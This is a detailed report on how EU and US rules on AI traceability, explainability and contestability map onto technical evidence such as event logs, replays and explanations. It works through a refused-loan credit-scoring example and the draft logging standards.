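# Matching legal demands for traceability, explainability and contestability of AI to technical evidence

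## The three demands, the rules behind them and one refused loan

Banks, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States want outsiders to be able to follow what such a system did, learn why it reached a decision, and dispute the result. Engineers have a growing range of outputs that could serve as evidence, from log files to cryptographic proofs. Matching these outputs to the legal demands is hard because statutes rarely name specific techniques, and techniques are rarely documented in terms of the legal duties they would meet.

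The laws demand traceability, explainability and contestability. Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards what a system did, with which data and in which version. Explainability is the ability to tell a given audience how a system or a particular decision came about. Contestability is the ability of the person a decision concerns (the affected person) to challenge it, have it reconsidered and, if it was wrong, have it changed.

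A system can be traceable, explainable or contestable without being the other two, though people often group all three under "transparency". Suppose a lender stores every application, the exact version of its model and the resulting score. A year after a refusal, an auditor can run the stored application through the stored model and get the same result, so the refusal is traceable. It isn't explainable, because the model combines thousands of small decision trees and nobody at the lender has worked out which facts about the applicant mattered. It isn't contestable either, because the lender hears no appeals.

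A credit union might have the opposite problem. It scores applicants with a one-page points table that a clerk can go through with them line by line, so its decisions are easy to explain. But it overwrites applicants' data every night and edits the table without keeping old copies, so six months later nobody can establish which data and which version of the table led to a given refusal. It also treats every refusal as final.

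Suppose a lender keeps no records of its model's runs and gives no reasons, but lets any refused applicant ask for a loan officer. The officer collects the documents afresh, decides without looking at the score, and has the authority to grant the loan. This makes the refusal contestable, though rather weakly, since the applicant has to argue without knowing what went wrong. Contestability depends on a procedure and on someone with the power to change the outcome. Technical evidence, such as a log or an explanation, can help that person reverse a bad refusal but cannot reverse it by itself.

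The three demands also differ in timing. The system has to write its log while it runs, though an inspector may read it years later. The bank's staff need an explanation of the system before they start using it, whereas a refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision soon after it. The applicant can challenge that decision only after receiving it.

### The rules

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some practices, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for things like chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. The high-risk duties include automatic logging and information for the people who operate a system. Separately, Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European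 Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's provisions and dates in July 2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers the processing of personal data, so it applies to a system that scores individuals whether or not the AI Act classes that system as high-risk. It gives people rights to information about automated decisions. In the main cases where it permits fully automated decisions with serious effects, it also gives them a right to human intervention and a right to contest the outcome. The AI Act does not displace these rights. Article 2(7), in its 2026 wording, leaves the GDPR unaffected except for two special rules, one on using sensitive data to detect bias and one on supervised test environments. A European lender therefore has to satisfy both laws.

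The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes properties of trustworthy AI, defines explainability and related terms, and suggests practices for organisations that want to achieve those properties. It gives a refused loan applicant no rights, and it has legal force only where a law or contract refers to it.

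US credit law is much older than any of these and has no provisions specific to AI. A federal rule called Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976. A creditor that refuses credit or worsens its terms must give the applicant an adverse action notice, or offer one on request, with the principal reasons, meaning the factors on which it actually based the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify two purposes behind the duty. Creditors who know that they must explain themselves should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn where they fell short can improve their record or correct errors in it. A 2026 rule removed the discriminatory effects test from Regulation B but left the notices in place. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 adds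 duties where the creditor relied on a credit report. The creditor must tell the consumer which agency supplied the report, and the consumer may dispute its contents, which contests the data directly but the decision only indirectly.

### Who owes the AI Act's duties

The AI Act divides its duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a vendor builds a credit-scoring model and a bank uses it, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

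Since the 2026 amendments, Article 3 of the Act has defined 70 terms, but "affected person" is not one of them. The phrase appears, unexplained, in the definition of AI literacy. This small omission fits the general design of the Act, which mostly regulates what companies owe to authorities and to one another. The Act deals with affected people, such as the loan applicant, in only a few places.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can qualify as a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. It can also qualify as a stand-alone system with a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The law firm Cooley names employment, education, law enforcement, credit and biometrics among the high-risk areas. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, deployers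 must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness.

### Standards, and why the dates moved

The Act states its technical requirements in general terms, so a provider may not know how detailed a log has to be. Harmonised standards are supposed to answer such questions. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, turning legal requirements into specifications that engineers can follow. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The presumption applies only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

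Following a recognised standard shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the public authorities, who must then disprove conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If a provider's logs followed a recognised logging standard, an inspector who thought them inadequate would have to show why. A provider can also comply without any standard, but then it has to make its own case from the words of the statute.

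The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including record-keeping through logs, information for a system's users, human oversight, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. None of the ten covers explaining a refusal to the person refused or hearing that person's objection. So even a complete set of standards would help most with traceability and explanations for professional users, and hardly at all with contestability.

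The set is far from complete. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its quality management. There was still no standard that carried the presumption for the contents of a log or an explanation.

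These delays are a large part of why the high-risk duties start later than planned. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI systems in Annex I products. The European Union gives the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons in the Omnibus's recitals. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is outside those sections and has its own date.

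Under the Commission's more flexible proposal, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes it, the duties would have started only after the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected that and chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the logging standard isn't ready by then, providers will have to defend their logs without it.

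Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that model without meeting the new high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. The provider must then comply in full, including the formal conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Private lending has no such deadline, so a scoring model that went on sale in November 2027 could lawfully remain in use for years without the Act's logging duty ever applying to it.

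### Artifacts, and five questions to ask of them

An artifact, in what follows, is a technical output that can serve as evidence. The main kinds are these:

- An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what happened in a running system.
- A replay runs the recorded inputs through the recorded model version again, to see whether the same output results.
- A provenance record documents the origin and history of data, a model or a piece of content.
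- A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a particular key and reveals any later alteration.
- A cryptographic proof lets an outsider verify a statement about a computation, in some cases without seeing the model or the data.
- Technical documentation and instructions for use describe a system's purpose, design and limits in words.
- A feature attribution assigns each input factor a number for its share in a model's output.
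- A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision.
- Stated reasoning is text in which a language model gives grounds for its own answer.
- An interpretability finding is a result about a model's internal workings, such as which components respond to a given concept.

Whether one of these satisfies a particular duty depends on five questions.

1. Who receives it? A list of forty attribution values may be useful to a bank's model-risk team and useless to the applicant. A one-sentence reason has the reverse problem.
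2. What does it describe: the whole system, the model inside it, or a single decision? A chart of the factors that matter most across all applicants describes the model. Someone whom the model refused for an unusual reason may not find that reason anywhere on the chart.
3. When must it exist? Nobody can write a genuine event log after the event. An attribution can wait, provided that the lender has kept the inputs and the model version.
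4. How accurate must it be? A rough account of the model may be enough to train staff. A notice of the actual grounds for a refusal has to meet a stricter standard.
5. Who can check it? Anyone with the public key can verify a signature. Checking an attribution takes access to the model, which applicants do not have. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, but that power belongs to the bodies and not to the applicant.

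The accuracy of an explanation is called faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually did. Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two measures can give the same explanation opposite ratings, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model gives a refusal score of 0.9 to anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and 0.1 to everyone else. An applicant has both, and the explanation names only the bankruptcy. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the named factor is kept and the rest are removed, and a small fall is good. The bankruptcy alone still yields 0.9, so the fall is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, a perfect result. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when only the named factor is removed, and a large fall is good. The judgment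 alone still yields 0.9, so the fall is again 0, the worst result this model allows.

Both measures are working correctly, but they test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, which it was, while comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depended on the bankruptcy, which it did not. Shanklin and colleagues argue on these grounds that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim, and that this choice should follow from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. That seems right, and it means that a lender reporting a high faithfulness score has not yet shown that it meets a legal duty of accuracy, because the score may come from testing a different claim from the one the law requires.

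### The refused loan

One example illustrates all the duties. A person applies for a loan, and the lender's model adds up penalty points for four features of the person's file: a short credit history, high card utilisation (the share of the available card limit in use), a past delinquency (a seriously late payment) and several recent inquiries (requests by other lenders to see the credit report).

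| What the model finds in the file | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Short credit history without high utilisation | 0 |
| High utilisation without a short credit history | 0 |
| Short credit history and high utilisation together | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 |

Let *h*, *u*, *d* and *q* stand for short history, high utilisation, delinquency and inquiries, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is then

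score = 4 × *h* × *u* + 3 × *d* + 2.5 × *q*

and the model refuses any application that scores above 6. This applicant has all four features, so the score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and the model refuses.

The weights come from Shanklin and colleagues, who use them to examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. What are called "points" here are log-odds in the paper, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The threshold of 6 and the starting score of zero for an applicant with none of the four features are additions for illustration.

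The 4 points arise only when short history and high utilisation occur together, so the formula does not determine how many belong to each factor. A method that gives each factor a number may divide the 4 points between the two, or it may count all 4 for each, since correcting either one alone would remove the whole amount. Because this example has only four factors and a one-line formula, a reader can compare the lender's explanation with what the model computed. An applicant facing a real lender cannot do that, and an inspector can do it only with access to the model and the data.

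## What the NIST framework asks for and when it carries legal weight

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST intended it for organisations of any size or sector, and for any use of AI. The framework is voluntary, but companies and lawmakers borrow its vocabulary, and at least one US state gives a legal advantage to companies that follow a framework of this kind.

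NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) consists mainly of 72 outcomes, short statements of what should be true of an organisation that manages its AI risks well. NIST sorts them into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities. A lender might name an executive who answers for its scoring model.
- Map covers the purpose and setting of a system. The lender writes down which applicants the model is for and whom it could harm.
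- Measure covers testing and tracking, such as checking how often the model is wrong.
- Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found, up to switching the model off.

NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map, but they can choose a subset of the outcomes and address them in any order.

### "What happened", "how" and "why"

NIST separates three properties by the question that each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the refused loan, the answers might be:

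- What happened: the current version of the model gave the application a score of 9.5, above the limit of 6, and refused it.
- How: the model added 4 points for a short history combined with high utilisation, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries.
- Why: the lender treats these features as signs that a borrower may not repay, and this applicant's file had all of them.

The distinction works here, but it blurs quickly. "We refused you because of a past delinquency" describes part of the mechanism, which NIST puts under explainability, but it also describes why the system made a particular prediction, which NIST puts under interpretability. The reasons in an adverse action notice, which most people would call an explanation, are therefore closer to NIST's interpretability than to its explainability. An applicant might also ask why a delinquency costs 3 points and not 2. The reason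 isn't in the formula but in the training data and the lender's design choices, which NIST puts under transparency.

NIST's transparency also differs from traceability. It depends on how much information reaches the people who interact with a system, so a lender that keeps perfect logs but shows them to nobody has traceability but little transparency. Contestability isn't among NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, though NIST notes that people often need transparency to get redress for a wrong output. NIST defines explainability as an account of a system's mechanism, so a contract that requires "explainability as defined by NIST" may not oblige anyone to tell an applicant which facts affected the decision.

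### The outcomes on documentation, explanation and appeal

Five of the outcomes bear most directly on the three demands.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | Artifacts that could serve as evidence | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 2.2 | Documents the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output | Instructions for use, technical documentation | How precisely to state the limits |
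| MEASURE 2.8 | Examines and documents risks to transparency and accountability | Event logs, provenance records, replay results | What to log and how long to keep it |
| MEASURE 2.9 | Explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context | Feature attributions, interpretability findings, validation reports | How accurate the explanation must be |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and uses the results in its evaluations | Records of appeals and their results | Who decides an appeal, and how soon |
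| MANAGE 4.1 | Carries out monitoring plans that include appeal and override | The plan, and log entries for each override | When someone must override the system |

MEASURE 2.8 is weaker than it first appears, because an organization can meet it by documenting risks without keeping the records needed to trace a decision. The credit union that overwrites its applicants' data every night could write a memo admitting that it cannot reconstruct old refusals and that this is a risk to accountability. The memo would meet the outcome as NIST wrote it, but the refusals would stay untraceable. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST says that keeping the provenance of training data "can assist" with transparency and accountability, but this is advice, not an outcome.

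The stated purpose of MEASURE 2.9 is "to inform responsible use and governance". This suggests that its intended audience is the lender's own staff, and a lender could achieve the outcome without telling applicants anything.

MEASURE 3.3 goes further than the other four because it connects appeals to measurement. Suppose 500 refused applicants appeal in a year, and loan officers reverse 40 refusals because the delinquency belonged to someone with a similar name. Those 40 cases should appear in the lender's error statistics, which might lead it to fix how it matches names. A record of each appeal's outcome is good evidence that the process exists and that somebody learns from it.

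NIST sets no threshold for any of these outcomes and leaves the choice of metrics and their required values to human judgement. In the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, NIST advises organisations to define their own acceptable limits for a system's performance. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation may decide not to measure a characteristic, provided it documents this.

### Four principles for explanations

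NIST had already given a more specific account of what makes an explanation good. In its internal report 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, NIST (2021) proposed the following:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
2. Meaningful: individual users can understand the explanations.
3. Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
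4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can satisfy one of these and fail another. If the lender tells the applicant "your income was too low", anyone can understand the reason, but it is inaccurate because the model did not use income. If the lender sends the scoring formula instead, the explanation is accurate but means little to most applicants.

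The accuracy of "Your card utilisation was too high" is harder to judge because, as with faithfulness, it depends on what the sentence claims. High utilisation did contribute to this refusal, but only because the applicant also had a short history. A reader could reasonably conclude that high utilisation lowers the score by itself, which is false in this model.

The principle of knowledge limits concerns whether the system should have produced a result at all. A newcomer to the country might have twenty years of spotless credit abroad but a domestic file that shows a short history, high utilisation and several recent inquiries. The score is then 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, and the model refuses the application. The lender can explain this refusal clearly and accurately. But if the lender built the model only on people whose whole credit history was domestic, the system has gone beyond its knowledge limits.

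The formula also has no way to abstain, because every combination of features yields a score. The lender would need a separate check that sends unusual files to a person, and an event log could show that the check ran. MAP 2.2 also covers knowledge limits, but it is less strict than the 2021 principle, which requires the system to stay within those limits and not just the organisation to document them.

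### The Generative AI Profile and the pending revision

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST released its Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, for systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST describes the profile as cross-sectoral, meaning it applies to a technology wherever organisations use it.

Provenance is one of the profile's four main concerns, alongside governance, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. NIST suggests that organisations document the origin and history of training data and generated content. This goes further than MEASURE 2.8 because it specifies something to record. The profile's guidance on appeal is more limited. It suggests that policies for user feedback include clear instructions and "any mechanisms for recourse", which leaves open whether any exist.

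NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, but had not released a new version by early December 2026. The online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* attributes the revision partly to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction affects the Govern outcomes on workforce diversity. The five outcomes in the table mention none of these subjects, so all five could remain unchanged, although NIST may revise more than it was told to.

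*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) is a concept note for a new profile that is in preparation. The profile will offer guidance to operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unlikely to cover refused loans in much detail.

The name may also change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

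### How voluntary text becomes binding

A legislature can give a voluntary framework legal force by making it part of a defence. Texas did this in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), a chapter of its Business and Commerce Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. The chapter prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company faces a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it cannot cure.

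A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review process, provided that the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Law firms have summarised this clause differently. Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with the NIST framework as a safe harbour by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a defence for companies that discover a violation through a risk review and also follow a recognised framework. The statute supports Shook's reading, because its list begins with the words "the defendant discovers a violation of this chapter through". A company that follows the NIST framework but learns of its violation from the attorney general's letter therefore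 can't rely on this clause.

The clause names the generative AI profile, not the base framework. A lender whose model only adds up points would presumably have to argue that the base framework counts as another recognised framework, which should not be difficult. Because the clause refers to the "most recent version", NIST can also change the conditions of a Texas defence by publishing a new edition of the profile, without any vote in Texas.

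All of this matters very little to a refused applicant, because the Texas chapter contains no right to reasons or to an appeal, and only the state can enforce it. A federally insured bank that obeys the banking laws also counts as complying with the chapter's ban on discrimination, so it would rarely need the defence in a lending case. NIST-style documentation could still be useful in an investigation. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may request a system's known limitations, its performance metrics and a description of how it is monitored. A lender that has followed MAP 2.2 and MANAGE 4.1 would have much of this ready.

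Colorado's AI Act defence, which older commentary usually gives as an example, was repealed before any company could use it. The 2024 Act would have given a defence to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or a comparable one. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced the Act, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

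The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops many of the earlier procedural duties, including impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Colorado has moved away from the internal risk management that NIST describes and towards measures that consumers can notice.

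Contracts are a simpler way to make the framework's requests binding. A bank that buys a scoring model can require the vendor to deliver the explanation and validation described in MEASURE 2.9, and a public agency can put the same condition in a tender. The vendor is then contractually obliged to provide the documents, whether or not NIST meant them to be mandatory. The parties can also add the numbers that NIST left out. For example, they might agree that a replay must reproduce every score exactly, or that the vendor must answer questions about a disputed score within five working days. The applicant isn't a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it, but may benefit if the bank can get answers from its vendor.

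### Auditing outcomes that have no thresholds

One fair objection is that nobody can audit a company against outcomes that have no pass mark. For example, one lender might compute feature attributions for 10,000 past refusals and test them against the model, while another files a two-page description from its vendor. Both could say they have explained, validated and documented the model. An auditor who finds the second lender's work inadequate cannot cite any wording in MEASURE 2.9 to prove it.

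NIST says the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context. A threshold suitable for lending would make no sense for a film recommender. NIST also points out that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure trustworthiness, and that organisations can game simple metrics.

The OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises national banks, similarly tells its examiners that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The guidance mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. Separate principles cover ordinary scoring models, but the same reasoning applies to them.

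This answer explains why NIST should not set one number for everybody, but not why the company under scrutiny should choose its own. Under MAP 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance, and an auditor can check its conduct against that document. If the lender promised to decide appeals within 30 days and took 90, the auditor can report a finding, but if it promised only to decide them "in reasonable time", the auditor has almost no basis for one.

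Compliance with the framework can therefore be audited, but only as strictly as each organisation allows. Narrower rules could fix this because they are written for a known context. NIST mentions possible profiles for hiring and fair housing, and a profile for lending could specify an accuracy test and a deadline for appeals. NIST also tells organisations to follow their sector's existing rules, and to define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves only where there are none. Until someone else sets specific limits, a Texas court deciding whether a lender "substantially complies" may have little to measure it against except the lender's own.

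## Traceability of operation and what event logs can show

Under NIST's framework, an organisation decides what to log. The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but specifies very little about what a credit-scoring model's log must contain, so a lender could comply with the Act and still be unable to reconstruct any of its refusals.

### The AI Act's clauses on logging

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text of the main clause, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant for these purposes:

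- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has modified it substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

All of these concern the system's general behaviour, and helping a person dispute a decision isn't among them.

Article 12 covers only a system's ability to record events. A vendor can satisfy it by building a logging function, but the article does not require a bank to leave that function on. The bank's duty comes less directly, from Article 26. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A careful vendor will therefore state in the instructions that logging must stay on.

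Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system, which gives them a reason to read the logs as well as store them. Suppose a bank sees in its logs that refusals doubled in the week after an update. If the bank concludes that the system may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, as the aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* explains.

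The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that searches a crowd for wanted people. The log must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. In a loan decision, the closest equivalent to the database would be the credit report, to the input the applicant's data, and to the verifier the officer who confirmed the refusal. A dispute over a refusal would probably depend on these facts, but Article 12 doesn't list them for credit systems.

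### How long the records last

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. Article 16(e), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, sets this duty for providers, and Article 19 gives the details. If the vendor hosts the scoring model, the vendor probably controls the record of each score, while the bank controls the record of what its loan officer did. Reconstructing the refusal then requires both records and a shared case number.

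| Rule | Who keeps records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | A period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | The same |
| AI Act, special rule in both articles | Financial institutions under EU governance rules | Automatic logs, as part of their financial-services documentation | Depends on financial-services law |
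| Regulation B, consumer credit | US creditor | The application, other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the reasons | 25 months after notifying the applicant |

A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial-services law also fulfils its monitoring duty, according to the wording activeMind.legal reproduces. The rule for banks' logs, which Cyberday quotes in full, doesn't specify whether the six-month minimum still applies. This will rarely matter, since banks usually have to keep records for years. A lender outside those governance rules might delete its logs after six months if it can argue that this period suits the system's purpose.

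Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a credit dispute. Someone refused credit in March may not learn until November, when a second lender also refuses, that their credit file contains someone else's late payment. By then, the first lender may have deleted its log. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an inspector could have a thorough description of the model but no record of how it processed this person's application.

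Regulation B works better here because its 25-month retention period starts when the creditor notifies the applicant. It also covers the information behind the individual decision. The official commentary lets a creditor that decides by computer keep only the data it entered, without the rest of the application. But the rule doesn't mention the model version, so a US creditor could keep every input and still be unable to run them through the same model again. An applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years, well after the retention period ends. A creditor that knows it is under investigation or being sued must keep the records until the matter ends.

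A retention period also achieves little if nobody can find the records. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### What the draft standards add

Standards bodies are drafting two documents to fill in the details. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a European draft of May 2026, connects logging to the AI Act. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* is the European edition of an international draft on logging in AI systems generally. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the split as deliberate, with the international text supplying the technical specification and *prEN 18229-1* linking it to the law.

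The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and usefully includes an expected change that does not occur. If the nightly delivery of credit reports fails, a scoring system may carry on with old data and report no error. A log that recorded only completed operations would not show the problem.

For Article 12, the draft defines traceability more narrowly than this report does, as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition does not include the applicant. A log might show that the approved version scored loan applications as intended throughout March without containing the data behind any particular refusal.

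The provider has to decide how much traceability is appropriate, partly by examining the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person is unaware of it. Discrimination in lending often becomes visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, which could take years, so this provision might require keeping logs for much longer than six months if a refusal counts as irreversible. A refused mortgage applicant can apply again, but the house may have gone to another buyer.

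The same draft sorts the events to log by purpose: hazards, possible substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. Providers must also keep reassessing which events to log. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, shows that the draft has separate clauses on log storage and retention and on log protection.

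The international draft describes individual log entries in more detail. An entry can have a time stamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing events and the precision of the time stamps. It must also specify what happens on failure, for instance when the log's memory is full.

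According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft's clause on required contents obliges logs to include error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with context such as time stamps and component identifiers. These records help engineers repair faults. But a model that refuses someone because of another person's late payment has not malfunctioned, so there is no error code to record. The draft also lists user requests and their outcomes among the triggers for logging, so the log should at least record that a refusal took place.

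"User redress" also appears in CEN's international draft as one possible objective of logging. But the draft defines an "AI user" as an organisation or entity that uses AI products, which here means the bank. According to VDE, third parties get access to logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. These conditions might suit an auditing firm, but they hardly suit a refused applicant who wants to see one entry.

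Neither draft had become a European standard by early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies adopted an exceptional package of measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. The public enquiry on the European draft opened on 28 May 2026, and *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives 27 July as the closing date. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists this draft as under development. The international text had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page also lists its European edition as a final draft.

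The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, and the European edition of the international standard on 14 June 2027. Even if both are published on time, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months to adapt their logs before 2 December 2027, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The presumption of conformity may take effect later than publication.

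### A log record for the refused loan

The aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and recommends an inference log with an entry for each run of the model, including its inputs, output and related details. An entry for the refused loan could look like the one below. The values are invented, and "in effect" marks a field without which the monitoring in Article 12 would hardly be possible.

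| Field | Recorded value | Does Article 12 require it for credit? | Use in a later dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 14:02:11 UTC | In effect | Establishing the order of events |
| Case number | Application 48213 | Not clearly | Finding this applicant's refusal |
| Input values | Oldest account 14 months; card utilisation 91%; one payment 90 days late; five inquiries in six months | Arguable | Finding wrong data |
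| Data source | Credit agency, report number and time of retrieval | Not clearly | Correcting an error where it arose |
| Preprocessing version | 2.4, in which "short" is under 24 months and "high" is over 80% | Probably | Checking how raw values became features |
| Model version | 3.2 | In effect | Running the right model again |
| Threshold | 6 | Probably | Checking that the score led to a refusal |
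| Output | 9.5, refuse | In effect | Establishing what the system recommended |
| Human action | Officer 17 confirmed the refusal at 14:07 | Arguable | Showing whether anyone reviewed the case |

Article 12 does not name any of these fields for credit systems. But a log can hardly leave out the model version, because nobody can identify a substantial modification without knowing what changed. The same applies to the preprocessing version and the threshold, since changing either can turn an approval into a refusal.

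It is unclear whether the Act requires logs of individual input values or only of their averages. A provider might argue that daily averages are enough to notice a shift in the applicants or their data. The aai-institute reads the clause on risks as a reason to log individual inference events, since these let an engineer identify the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. This reading is better for credit, where a wrong value in one file can cause a wrong refusal but barely change an average. However, it is inferred from the Act's purposes, and a provider would have grounds to dispute it.

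### Running the decision again

With a complete record, an auditor can replay the refusal using preprocessing 2.4 and model 3.2 and compare the result with the recorded score of 9.5. A match shows that these inputs and this model produce this score, but not that the inputs were correct. Deciding the case again with corrected data is a separate exercise.

Replay can give the wrong result if the auditor has kept the model but not the preprocessing. Suppose the lender has since raised its limit for high utilisation from 80% to 95%. The applicant's 91% no longer counts as high, so the model doesn't add the 4 points for a short history combined with high utilisation. The score is now 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, below the threshold of 6, and the model grants the loan. The auditor might conclude that the original refusal was a malfunction, when the result differs because the lender later changed a setting.

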